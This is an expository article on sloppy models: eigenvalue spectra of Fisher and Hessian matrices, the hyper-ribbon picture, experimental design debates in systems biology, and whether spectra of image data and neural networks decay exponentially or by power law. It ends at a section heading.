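# Sloppy eigenvalue spectra in learning problems: exponential decay, hyper-ribbons and the number of directions that matter

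## Stiff and sloppy directions in a fitted model

A mathematical model with several adjustable parameters is sloppy if a few combinations of the parameters control nearly all of its predictions, while other combinations can change by large factors with hardly any visible effect. Physicists around James Sethna at Cornell University named the pattern in the early 2000s while fitting a model of chemical signalling in rat cells, and it has since turned up in models of atoms, particle accelerators and insect flight. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, reported it in deep neural networks and in the data sets used to train them. The evidence for sloppiness is usually that the eigenvalues of a certain matrix, listed from largest to smallest, shrink by a roughly constant factor from one to the next.

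### From parameters to predictions

A model here is a rule that turns parameter values into predictions. If a quantity will be measured at three fixed times, for example, each choice of parameters gives three predicted values. These are the coordinates of a point in *prediction space*, which has one coordinate for each prediction. The *model manifold* is the set of all points the model can reach as its parameters vary. The measured data are also a point in this space, usually slightly off the manifold because of noise. The usual least-squares loss is half the sum of the squared differences between prediction and measurement, which is half the squared distance between the two points. Fitting the model by least squares therefore means finding the point on the manifold nearest to the data. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2010) used this picture in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares* to explain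 why such fits are often so hard.

A small step δ in the parameters moves the predictions by Jδ, where J is the *Jacobian*, a table of slopes with one row for each prediction and one column for each parameter. The squared length of this movement is δᵀJᵀJδ, so the matrix JᵀJ determines how sensitive the predictions are to any small step. An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the stretching factor is the *eigenvalue*. Because JᵀJ is symmetric, it has as many perpendicular eigenvectors as the model has parameters. None of its eigenvalues is negative, because δᵀJᵀJδ is a squared length.

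A step of length a along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has a squared movement in prediction space of a²λ, so it moves the predictions by a√λ, and sensitivity is proportional to √λ. Moving the predictions by a fixed distance ε therefore takes a step of length ε/√λ. All the steps that move them by exactly ε form an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the eigenvectors, with these lengths as its half-lengths. The short axes are the *stiff directions*, where a small change spoils the fit, and the long axes are the *sloppy directions*. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, by Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, draws its models' sensitivities as ellipsoids of this kind. If the largest eigenvalue is a million times the smallest, the ellipsoid's longest axis is a thousand times its shortest.

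### Two decaying exponentials

The standard toy example is small enough to work by hand. A signal is the sum of two decays,

y(t) = exp(−k₁t) + exp(−k₂t),

and an experimenter observes only the sum, at t = 0.5, 1 and 2. Let the true rates be k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 1.2, and take the logarithms of the rates as parameters, so that a step of 0.01 means a change of one percent whatever the size of the rate. The slope of y with respect to log k is then −kt·exp(−kt). The first two columns of slopes below are the Jacobian. The last two show what happens when both log-rates rise by the same amount, and when one rises and the other falls.

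| Time | log k₁ rises | log k₂ rises | both rise | log k₁ rises, log k₂ falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.63 | +0.03 |
| 1 | −0.37 | −0.36 | −0.73 | −0.01 |
| 2 | −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.49 | −0.05 |

The two columns of the Jacobian are nearly the same because two exponentials with similar rates have similar shapes. JᵀJ has 0.3006 and 0.2865 on the diagonal and 0.2918 off it. Its eigenvalues are about 0.585 and 0.0017, a ratio near 350. The stiff direction is the eigenvector of the larger eigenvalue, (0.72, 0.70), which raises both rates together. The sloppy direction is the eigenvector of the smaller one, (0.70, −0.72), which raises one rate and lowers the other. Since √350 is about 19, a step in the sloppy direction can be about 19 times as long as one in the stiff direction for the same change in the fit.

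If each measurement has an error of 0.01, a stiff step of 0.013 in the log-rates moves the predictions by as much as the error. A sloppy step has to be 0.24 to have the same effect, which takes k₁ from 1 to about 1.19 and k₂ from 1.2 to about 1.01. This nearly exchanges the two rates, and a complete exchange would leave every prediction unchanged because the order of the terms doesn't affect their sum. The ellipsoid, which is based on slopes at one point, therefore understates how far the rates can move here. In general it is a good guide for small steps, but people are tempted to take large steps in sloppy directions.

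More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. In *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, Waterfall, Casey and colleagues derived the matrix for continuous observation spread evenly over the logarithm of time. Its entries are proportional to kᵢkⱼ/(kᵢ + kⱼ)². For rates of 1 and 1.2 the eigenvalue ratio is about 240, little better than the 350 from three measurements, because changing one rate can still largely make up for a change in the other.

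### The Fisher information matrix, the Hessian and the input correlation matrix

Three matrices share the work in this literature, and authors move between them freely.

The *Fisher information matrix* is defined for any model that assigns probabilities to outcomes. Each entry is the product of the slopes of an outcome's log-probability with respect to two parameters, averaged over outcomes drawn from the model itself. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) describes the matrix as a measure of distance between parameter settings in units of standard deviations, so two settings are close if they are hard to distinguish from data. A least-squares model fits this definition once its predictions carry Gaussian noise of unit variance. The log-probability of a measurement y around a prediction f is then −½(y − f)² plus a constant, and its slope is (y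 − f) times the slope of f. Because (y − f)² averages to one, the Fisher matrix equals JᵀJ. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) credits Heskes (2000) with this identity. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) warns against confusing the slopes of predictions in JᵀJ with slopes of the loss, whose products make a different matrix.

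The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and it describes the curvature of the loss surface. For squared loss it equals JᵀJ plus a second term, in which each residual (prediction minus measurement) multiplies the second derivatives of that prediction. The second term vanishes at a perfect fit, where the residuals are zero. Transtrum and colleagues note that it is usually small near a good fit, so the Hessian is close to the Fisher matrix there. Far from a good fit, the two matrices can differ greatly.

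The *input correlation matrix* is the average of x times x-transpose over the inputs x, so it does not depend on the model. Its eigenvalues measure how much the data vary along each eigenvector.

For a linear model with squared loss, the Hessian, the Fisher matrix and the input correlation matrix are equal. Let the prediction be w·x, let the n inputs be the rows of a matrix X, and let the loss be the sum of squared errors divided by 2n. The Jacobian of the predictions is X for any weights w. The second derivatives of the predictions are zero, so the Hessian is XᵀX/n even where the fit is poor. The Fisher matrix, averaged over examples, is also XᵀX/n, which is the definition of the input correlation matrix.

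*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) uses K = XXᵀ/n, which has a row for each example, instead of XᵀX/n, which has a row for each input coordinate. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, because if XᵀXv = μv, then multiplying both sides by X gives XXᵀ(Xv) = μ(Xv). The same swap helps when a matrix is too large to handle directly. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate the Fisher spectrum of an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, by sampling 1,500 images with ten classes each and taking the eigenvalues of the resulting 15,000-by-15,000 matrix.

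The spectrum of a linear model therefore comes entirely from its data. Waterfall and colleagues list fitting a plane to a cloud of points as a problem that is *not* sloppy, which is right for their random cloud because it varies about equally in all directions. The same linear fit is sloppy if the inputs vary enormously more in some directions than in others. The spectrum of a deep network is less closely tied to its data. One theorem of Yang and colleagues bounds the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of the Hessian and of the Fisher matrix by the trace of the input correlation matrix times a factor that depends on the weights, but a bound on the sum only loosely constrains the individual eigenvalues.

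### Reading a spectrum

An exponentially decaying spectrum has λᵢ proportional to exp(−ci), where λᵢ is the i-th largest eigenvalue and c is the *decay rate*. Each step down the list divides the eigenvalue by e^c. In a *power-law spectrum*, λᵢ is proportional to i^(−α), so each doubling of i divides the eigenvalue by 2^α, and neighbouring eigenvalues far down the list are almost equal. The table compares an exponential with c = 0.05 and a power law with α = 1.35.

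| Position i | Exponential, c = 0.05 | Power law, α = 1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.0071 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The power law drops faster at the start and is still far from negligible when the exponential has all but vanished.

Two plots distinguish an exponential spectrum from a power law. When the natural logarithm of the eigenvalue is plotted against the index i, an exponential spectrum is a straight line with slope −c. On a base-10 axis the slope is −c/2.3, so c = 2.3 means the eigenvalue falls tenfold at each step. A power law falls steeply on this plot and then flattens out. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line with slope −α, and an exponential curves downward ever more steeply.

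Real spectra rarely follow a clean power law. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) deals with probability distributions, but its warning applies here too: a straight line on doubly logarithmic axes is necessary for a power law but not sufficient. The fitted exponent also depends on the range. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) reports an exponent of 1.35 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, when fitting positions 11 to 200 in the spectrum, and 1.29 when fitting positions 1 to 100.

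Fitting both laws over the same range of eigenvalues and comparing their errors on held-out data is a better test than judging by eye. In *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?*, Karimian, Mohades and Lederer (2026) did this with image patches. They left out the first seven eigenvalues, which reflect overall brightness and colour, and the far tail, where a limited sample estimates eigenvalues badly.

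For large networks, researchers often plot the density of eigenvalues instead of the sorted list. Eigenvalues spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale have a density proportional to 1/λ, which Bauer and colleagues report for the small eigenvalues of their trained classifier. A power-law spectrum, in which the nth largest eigenvalue is proportional to n^−α, has a steeper density, proportional to λ^−(1 + 1/α). The two densities are hard to tell apart in a histogram when α is large.

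Quinn and colleagues call a model sloppy when its eigenvalues are roughly equally spaced on a logarithmic scale over several powers of ten. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) proposes a rough cut-off, with the smallest eigenvalue below about a thousandth of the largest, but notes that earlier work drew no clear line. The two-exponential example, whose largest eigenvalue is 350 times its smallest, would just miss this cut-off. *Duplication-divergence inspired model for growing scientific collaboration networks* (2026) describes its own fit, whose eigenvalues span a factor of about a hundred, as "only mildly sloppy".

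Sloppy directions have small but nonzero eigenvalues, so the parameters can be recovered in principle, but the required precision grows quickly as the eigenvalues shrink. If the signal had been exp(−(k₁ + k₂)t), only the sum of the rates would matter, one eigenvalue would be exactly zero, and no experiment of this type could separate k₁ from k₂.

The *effective dimension*, the number of eigenvalues above a threshold τ, is usually what matters in practice. Noise, regularization (a penalty that holds parameters near zero) or limited training time may set τ. A smoother version sums λ/(λ + τ) over all eigenvalues, so a direction counts for nearly one when λ is far above τ and nearly zero when λ is far below it. In the two-exponential example with τ = 0.01, the plain count is 1 and the smooth version is 1.13.

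### The hyper-ribbon

Eigenvalues have the drawback of depending on the choice of parameters. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, point out that changing the units of one rate from hertz to kilohertz multiplies a row and a column of the Fisher matrix by a thousand without changing any prediction. Using the logarithms of the parameters removes the dependence on units, but not the dependence on other changes of parameters. Waterfall and colleagues show that fitting a polynomial to data between 0 and 1 gives a very sloppy Hessian when the parameters are the coefficients of 1, x, x² and so on. Writing the same polynomials as sums of Legendre polynomials, which are chosen to be mutually perpendicular on that interval, turns the Hessian into the identity matrix, with every eigenvalue equal to one.

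The shape of the model manifold does not have this defect, because the set of reachable predictions is the same however one labels the parameters. For the two exponentials it is a curved sheet in three-dimensional space. Let both rates run from zero to infinity. The sheet then has corners at (2, 2, 2), where neither term decays, at (1, 1, 1), where one term has gone and the other stays put, and at (0, 0, 0). Its extent along the diagonal through these corners is 3.46. In the perpendicular direction that contrasts the earliest prediction with the latest, its extent is 0.67. In the one direction left, which sets the middle prediction against the average of the other two, it is 0.17. (The sheet itself has no thickness; 0.17 is the room that its bending takes up.)

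That is the shape of a ribbon, about five times as long as it is wide and four times as wide as it is thick. A *hyper-ribbon* has the same shape in more dimensions, with widths that keep shrinking by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next. Quinn and colleagues measure the widths of real models by following the straightest possible paths across the manifold, from a good fit out to the edges in both directions. Transtrum and colleagues found that the square roots of the Fisher eigenvalues approximate these widths well when the parameters are logarithms. This is some reassurance about the many published spectra that rely on eigenvalues alone.

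Many scientific models have a narrow model manifold because they can make only a limited range of predictions, and it has been proved that smooth predictions cause this. A deep network with enough parameters, however, can fit even random labels, so its model manifold fills the space of possible predictions instead of forming a ribbon. Mao and colleagues therefore distinguish the *training manifold*, the much smaller set of predictions that networks pass through during training. If that set is narrow, limited flexibility cannot be the reason, so they look for the cause in the data.

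Three questions remain. The first is how measured spectra decay, that is, whether they form a straight line on the first or second kind of plot, and over what range. The second is why they decay, since smooth functions, uneven data and the training procedure could each produce a steep spectrum. The third is what the decay implies for learning, in particular how many directions a learner must fit and whether it can safely ignore the rest. The answer to the third question depends heavily on how the spectrum decays, because a power-law spectrum has a long tail of small but not negligible eigenvalues, as the table above shows.

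## What spectra of fitted scientific models show

The first sloppy spectrum came from a model of how PC12 cells, a line derived from a rat tumour, respond to the growth factors EGF and NGF. Both proteins switch on a network of enzymes that leads to one called ERK. Kevin Brown, James Sethna and colleagues modelled the network with differential equations and fitted the 48 unknown constants to 68 measurements from 14 experiments. Gutenkunst and colleagues recount that each constant's 95% confidence interval spanned more than a factor of 50, and that the eigenvalues were about evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The fitted model still gave precise predictions for new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

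### Seventeen models, 48 exponentials and a plane

To find out whether this model was unusual, Gutenkunst and colleagues collected 17 models of the cell cycle, daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling, mostly from the online database BioModels. The smallest has about ten parameters and the largest more than 200. Most of the original modellers had not systematically fitted or measured their parameters, so the survey used simulated curves of every chemical species over time, computed at the published parameter values. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how strongly small changes in the logarithms of the parameters alter these curves, and took the eigenvalues of the resulting Hessian. In all but one of the models, the eigenvalues span more than a factor of a million. They are spaced about evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap separating important parameter combinations from unimportant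 ones.

Most eigenvectors mix many parameters, so a modeller cannot pick out a few important constants and ignore the rest. The Hessian describes only small parameter changes, but for the signalling model Brown and Sethna also sampled many parameter sets that fit the data, and the spread of these samples was similarly sloppy.

Having many parameters is not enough to produce such a spectrum. Waterfall and colleagues compared the signalling model with two textbook fits, each with 48 parameters. One was a sum of 48 decaying exponentials, with random rates spread over a factor of about 10²¹. Its spectrum resembles that of the signalling model. The other was a plane in 48 dimensions, fitted to 68 random points to match the number of measurements in the signalling model. Its eigenvalues are all similar in size. For random data in these proportions, the standard formula for random matrices gives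 a largest eigenvalue about 130 times the smallest, far short of a million.

As with two exponentials, better data of the same kind do not remove the wide spread of eigenvalues. Waterfall and colleagues assumed the correct model and a complete record of the decay of a mixture of twelve common radioactive isotopes, and each eigenvalue was still nearly ten times smaller than the one before.

### Loose parameters and tight predictions

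Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should expect to recover predictions from a fit, but not parameters. To test the claim about parameters, they supposed that each of the 17 models fits its data perfectly, with 100 data points per parameter and a 10% error on each point. In most of the models, many parameters still had an uncertainty of more than 100%.

The arithmetic makes this less surprising. A model with 48 parameters would have 4,800 data points. The Fisher matrix scales with the number of points divided by the squared error, here a factor of 480,000, so an eigenvalue of one millionth would become 0.48. The standard error in that direction is one over the square root of 0.48, or about 1.4 in the natural logarithm, which is a factor of about four.

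The two exponentials from the previous section show how a model can predict well even when its parameters are poorly known. A fit with a measurement error of 0.01 fixes the stiff combination of the log-rates to within 0.013 but the sloppy one only to within 0.24, which leaves each rate uncertain by about 17%. The three fitted values, taken together, are still off by only about 0.014, because most of the parameter error lies in the sloppy combination, which has little effect on them. Measuring each rate separately to within 10% would give better estimates of both rates but worse predictions. Separate measurements spread the error over both combinations, so the error in the stiff one would grow from 0.013 to 0.1, and the three predicted values would be off by about 0.077, more than five times as much as with the fit.

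Gutenkunst and colleagues ran the same comparison on the signalling model. They predicted the activity of ERK over time after a dose of EGF, with one branch of the network blocked. Only 24 of the 48 parameters affect this prediction. The original fit gave a tight prediction, although it had determined none of the 24 to better than a factor of 50. Matching it with direct measurements would require measuring all 24 to within 25%, which would be hard to do in a living cell for even one of them. For about 18 of the 24, leaving just that one parameter known only to within a factor of 1,000 made the prediction useless. These direct measurements were hypothetical and the comparison covers one model, but the result agrees with the toy example.

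Eigenvalues are a poor guide to the size of prediction errors, however. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) compared error bars from the Hessian with those from a large sample of acceptable parameter sets. For one prediction of the signalling model, the Hessian overestimated the uncertainty so greatly that an experiment could have refuted the model only by using the sampled error bars. The Hessian can also underestimate uncertainty. In a sloppy direction the quadratic term is tiny by definition, so higher-order terms, which the Hessian leaves out, determine how far the parameters can move.

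### Diffusion and magnets at low resolution

Machta, Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2013) found sloppiness in two models from physics, but only when they observed the systems coarsely. In the first model, particles hop along a line, and the parameters are the rates of hopping to each nearby site. After one step, different parameter settings are easy to tell apart from the particles' positions. After many steps, the distribution of positions approaches a bell curve whatever the hopping rates. Transtrum and colleagues explain that only the total number of particles, their average velocity and the diffusion constant then remain stiff.

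The second was the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that influence one another. At long distances, its stiff directions are the few parameter combinations already classified as relevant in renormalization group theory, which describes how a system looks at different scales. In both cases, only the observations changed and the model stayed the same.

### The design of the experiment

If observation matters this much, sloppiness may be a property of the experiments rather than the models. The survey helped start a broad discussion, described in the review *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology*, about whether modelling living systems has fundamental limits. Much of that discussion concerned experimental design.

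Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz (2014), in *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models*, looked at the *sensitivity matrix* S. This is another name for the Jacobian, so near a good fit the Hessian is about SᵀS. They filled S with random numbers and added structure step by step:

| Structure of S | Powers of ten that the eigenvalues span |
|---|---|
| 30 parameters, 100 independent measurements | about 1 |
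| Each row closely resembles the one before | about 4 |
| Blocks of similar rows, with 95% of entries zero | about 6, nearly evenly spaced |

Rows are similar when an experimenter samples the same quantity at closely spaced times, and entries are zero when a measurement does not depend on a parameter. The last matrix therefore has the structure of a typical biological data set, and its spectrum looks like those in the survey although it contains no biology.

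Tönsing and colleagues then looked for a way to narrow the spectrum. They used a gene network with 29 parameters and 53,040 possible measurements, which differed in the species, the time and the genes disturbed. They searched for sets of measurements that maximize the determinant of SᵀS and took the set with the narrowest spectrum. It had only 54 measurements, and its largest eigenvalue was about 55 times its smallest. This result depends on scaling every row of S to the same length, which is reasonable only if an experimenter can reduce the noise of any measurement at will. If the noise is reduced by simple averaging, a measurement that is a hundred times less sensitive than another would need 10,000 repeats to match it.

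Gutenkunst and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this in their survey, writing that exhaustive experiments designed to isolate each parameter would not give a sloppy spectrum. They also tested whether the spectrum merely reflects fast and slow reactions or large and small concentrations. When they set every rate constant and concentration in the signalling model to one, the eigenvalues still spread about evenly across five powers of ten. Differences of scale therefore cannot be the whole cause, but the test does not address Tönsing and colleagues' point about sampling, because it still used continuous curves over time.

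Tönsing and colleagues also suggested that the resemblance to diffusion and the Ising model is a coincidence, but their simulations do not support that. The physics results fit well with their main point, because coarse observation is itself a choice of measurements.

Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010), in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, had challenged the pessimism about parameters using the same signalling model. They simulated 164,500 experiments, each with some dose of EGF, NGF or both and up to three proteins made a hundred times more or less abundant. The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter directions to within 10%. They then added experiments one at a time, each time choosing the one that fixed the most new directions. Five were enough for all 48 parameters, because each experiment was informative where the others were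 not. Even 20 experiments were not enough when they were chosen at random or for how well each did on its own. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013), in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, continued this work on the same pathway, again with simulated experiments.

Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011), of the Cornell group, replied in *Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”* that the comparison was not quite fair, because part of the improvement came from a much larger number of effective data points. The five experiments supply about 7,000 points, against 68 in the original fit. A hundred times as much data of the same kind would shrink every error tenfold and leave the ratios between eigenvalues unchanged. Directions whose eigenvalues lie many powers of ten below the rest would still be poorly constrained,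 so much of the improvement must have come from the choice of experiments.

A more serious problem is that the model may be wrong. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, built a more detailed version of the signalling model, with 70 parameters, to stand in for reality. They used it to simulate the five experiments of Apgar and colleagues and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results. The sum of squared errors, in units of the noise, was never below 96,000, whereas an adequate model would have given about 7,000. The parameters were still fairly well determined, to within about 40%, but the effective error bars on predictions covered almost the whole possible range. The same model had predicted well when fitted to the original, uninformative experiments.

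This "reality" was a simulation, but White and colleagues found the same thing in real data on DNA repair in irradiated mice. A six-parameter model fitted 19 experiments acceptably and reproduced an effect of the order in which the mice received a large and a small dose. When the researchers added 16 more experiments (nine new designs and seven repeats), the model no longer fitted and could not predict that effect.

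Their explanation is that an experiment which makes the model's small eigenvalues larger also makes the details that the model leaves out more visible. The argument can be made quantitative. Suppose the model keeps the largest eigenvalues of a more complete one, down to λ₀, and that each omitted eigenvalue is r times the one before. Each omitted direction adds roughly its eigenvalue to the squared error, so together they add λ₀(r + r² + …) = λ₀r/(1 − r). With M data points and N parameters, this error stays below the noise if

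λ₀ < (M − N)(1 − r)/r.

For a spectrum with decay rate c, r is e^(−c), and the limit becomes (M − N)(e^c − 1). The faster the decay, the more safely a modeller can leave out the remaining directions. When the decay is slow, many omitted directions have eigenvalues just below that of the last one kept, and their effects add up.

None of this refutes the calculation by Apgar and colleagues, which assumes that the model is correct. A bad fit can reveal what the model lacks, but it is a problem for anyone who wants predictions. When a model is only roughly right, White and colleagues recommend using experiments that resemble the situation one wants to predict and not trying to estimate the sloppy parameters precisely.

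The design methods also have a technical weakness, because they often rely on the Fisher matrix at a single best fit. *Trajectory-oriented Bayesian experiment design versus Fisher A-optimal design* (2012) compared this approach with a Bayesian one that uses no local approximation. On a 12-parameter model with several sloppy parameters, the Bayesian designs were clearly better at reducing the uncertainty of both parameters and predictions.

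### Sloppy does not mean unidentifiable

Many modellers concluded from the survey that they could stop estimating parameters. In *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto objected that this confuses sloppiness, which depends on the ratios between eigenvalues, with imprecision in the parameter estimates, which depends on the eigenvalues' absolute size. An experiment that halves every axis of the uncertainty ellipsoid makes all the parameter estimates more precise but leaves the model exactly as sloppy.

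A study of six sloppy models, including the signalling model, found that perfect data would determine the parameters of all six, at least within some neighbourhood of the true values. Noisy data can also be sufficient. For a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters, well-chosen additional experiments reduced the average confidence interval to 4.7% and the widest to 10.5%, although the model remained sloppy.

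Reducing sloppiness can even be the wrong goal. For a six-gene network and a fixed budget, Chis and colleagues compared a design that minimizes sloppiness with one that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue. The first gave a spectrum narrower by a factor of about 24, but its confidence intervals were wider, averaging 22.8% compared with 16.9% for the second.

White and colleagues, who work on sloppy models, accept the distinction but add that the two properties usually occur together, since a spectrum that spans many powers of ten tends to include eigenvalues too small for the available data to determine the corresponding parameter combinations. The survey's practical warning therefore still holds for ordinary data sets, but a sloppy spectrum alone does not prove that the parameters cannot be estimated.

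### Changing the parameters

White and colleagues point out that a suitable change of parameters can make the eigenvalues at a given point any positive numbers. Sloppiness could therefore be an artifact of how modellers write their equations.

Two replies defend the usual choice of parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues argue that rate constants and binding strengths have a special status because experimenters and evolution both act on them. Waterfall and colleagues add that removing sloppiness from a nonlinear model would take a nonlinear and often ambiguous change of parameters, and that the new parameters would have no biological meaning. These are good reasons to care how well data determine the rate constants. But the spectrum still depends on the choice of parameters as well as on the model's predictions, so later work measures the widths of the model manifold instead.

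One can also remove the sloppy directions and check whether anything is lost. Transtrum and colleagues report that this approach reduced the signalling model from 29 equations and 48 parameters to six equations and 12 parameters. The smaller model fits the original data, makes the same predictions and is not sloppy. One of its parameters combines seven of the old ones. For those experiments, this is stronger evidence that 12 parameters are enough than a list of eigenvalues would be.

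### How far a survey of 17 models reaches

The 17 models were not a random sample. They came mostly from one database, describe similar kinds of chemistry, and include the model that prompted the survey. Even if they had been a random sample, finding no exception among them would be compatible with up to about 16% of all such models not being sloppy, at the usual 95% confidence. The survey also assumed that every species was observed at every moment, and the results on experimental design show that a different type of observation can give a different spectrum for the same equations. Jagadeesan, Raman and Tangirala (2023), in *Sloppiness*, wrote that critical questions about the property were still unanswered. They describe it without eigenvalues, as the presence of large regions of parameter space in which the predictions are nearly identical.

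The survey is more informative about the shape of the spectra, even though Gutenkunst and colleagues judged this by eye. If 48 eigenvalues span six powers of ten and decay exponentially, the 24th is about 900 times smaller than the first. If they follow a power law with the same endpoints, it is about 85,000 times smaller. This difference is easy to see in a plot, and the even spacing of the published spectra on a logarithmic scale favours the exponential. But these spectra have at most a few hundred eigenvalues, so they provide no evidence about the ten-thousandth eigenvalue of a large data set or network.

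## Measured spectra of data sets and trained networks: exponential or power law

Researchers have reported both exponential and power-law spectra, sometimes for similar networks. An image data set has thousands of directions, and a neural network can have billions. The two laws predict very different tails for spectra this long, so measurements should be able to distinguish them.

### Images, text and sound

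Mao and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix for images, text and sound. The images were raw pixels from CIFAR-10. The text was WikiText, cut into sequences of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). They ran each sequence through the language model BERT and joined the outputs of its last layer into one long vector. The sound data were spectrograms, which record the energy at each pitch over time, made from one-second clips of birds in AudioSet. In all three spectra, the first few eigenvalues drop sharply, and the rest are spaced almost evenly on a logarithmic scale over a very large range.

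*Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues, 2024) reports the same shape across a wider set of visual data. Many of its spectra span more than a factor of a million, with a long tail that is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, as in exponential decay. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), but five directions hold 90% of the variance.

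No single exponential can both put 90% of the total in its first five eigenvalues and fall by only a factor of a million over 3,000 directions. An exponential with decay rate c puts a share of 1 − e^(−5c) in its first five eigenvalues, so a share of 90% needs c to be about 0.46. The hundredth eigenvalue would then be about 10²⁰ times smaller than the first. The slower fall needs a c of only about 0.005. The decay rate of such a data set therefore describes its tail, where the eigenvalues fall about a hundred times more slowly than at the start.

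Some of the initial drop may also be trivial, because the input correlation matrix is computed without subtracting the average image. When all pixel values are positive, the first eigenvector lies close to that average image and its eigenvalue is much larger than the others. Subtracting the average can shift the rest of the sorted list by at most one place. The share of variance in the first five directions therefore depends heavily on how the data were prepared, but the shape of the tail hardly does.

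A long tail could also come from camera noise or from too few images. Noise of equal strength in every pixel adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so a tail made of noise would be flat. Ramesh and colleagues estimated the noise variance in M3ED, a data set of outdoor driving scenes and other recordings, at 1.41, well below the smallest eigenvalue. To test for sampling error, they drew 50 random samples of CIFAR-10 at each of three sizes, from 5,000 to 20,000 images, and sorted the eigenvectors of each sample into ten bands. Corresponding bands from different samples spanned similar subspaces, even in the tail, though the leading bands agreed better. The directions with small eigenvalues are therefore a stable property of the images, at least in these two data sets.

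In some vision tasks, the correct answers are also images, such as depth maps, which give the distance of every pixel, and optical-flow maps, which give each pixel's motion between frames. Ramesh and colleagues found the same steep spectra in these maps.

### The power law of natural images

Vision scientists had long described photographs by a power law. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. In natural scenes, the amplitude of these waves falls roughly as 1/frequency, so their power, the square of the amplitude, falls roughly as 1/frequency². Bauer and colleagues use a measured exponent of about 1.8 instead of 2 in a calculation about the spacing of light receptors in the eye.

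To compare this with a list of eigenvalues, frequency must be converted into position in the list. If every part of an image is statistically like every other part, the waves are the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix and their powers are the eigenvalues. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency below f grows as f², so a wave of frequency f has a position i proportional to f². A power of 1/f² becomes an eigenvalue proportional to 1/i, and 1/f^1.8 becomes i^(−0.9). Ramesh and colleagues found that the leading eigenvectors of their data overlap strongly with low-frequency waves, which supports this conversion. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu fitted positions 11 to 200 of the CIFAR-10 spectrum and found a somewhat steeper decay, with an exponent of 1.35.

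Neither exponent can produce the measured range, which is a factor of a million. Over 3,072 directions, a power law with exponent 0.9 spans a factor of about 1,400, and one with exponent 1.35 spans about 50,000. The spectrum must therefore fall faster somewhere, and it does so in the straight tail on the semi-logarithmic plots. The two descriptions of image data are compatible because a power law fits the first few hundred directions and something closer to an exponential fits the rest. One likely cause of the change is that shrinking a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels blurs it, which weakens the finest waves most.

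### Outliers, about one for each class

Studies of network spectra began with the few largest eigenvalues. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), Sagun, Bottou and LeCun computed the exact Hessian of small trained networks and found a mass of eigenvalues at zero and a discrete set of larger ones that depended on the data. When they kept the architecture but replaced handwritten digits with random patterns, the spectrum looked very different both before and after training. Papyan measured larger networks in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) and also found a bulk near zero and a few outliers.

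The number of outliers is usually about the number of classes the network has to tell apart. Bauer and colleagues observed this in ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier they trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 until it made no errors on the training images.

The structure of the Fisher matrix makes it plausible that a classifier with C classes has about C large eigenvalues. The matrix is a weighted average of terms ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of one class's log-probability on one image with respect to all the weights. If images of the same class have similar gradients, the vectors g form C clusters, one for each class. The average is then the sum of a part built from the cluster centres, which has at most C nonzero eigenvalues, and a part that comes from the scatter around the centres. If the centres are large compared with the scatter, about C eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.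 These eigenvalues reflect the labels and give almost no information about whether the thousands of smaller eigenvalues follow an exponential or a power law.

Two theoretical studies derive a split spectrum without relying on uneven data. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) analyses deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearities, on inputs that vary equally in all directions. The main part of the Hessian still separates into three groups of eigenvalues, under a condition that involves the number of layers. Arjevani's *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) starts from a problem that is close to the real one but highly symmetric, so many of its eigenvalues are zero and many others are equal. Moving back to the real problem breaks the symmetry and turns the groups of equal eigenvalues into the observed bulk, clusters and outliers. The analysis covers three-layer networks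 in detail and extends to convolutional networks and transformers. Outliers alone are therefore weak evidence that a network's spectrum comes from its data.

### Spectra that resemble the data

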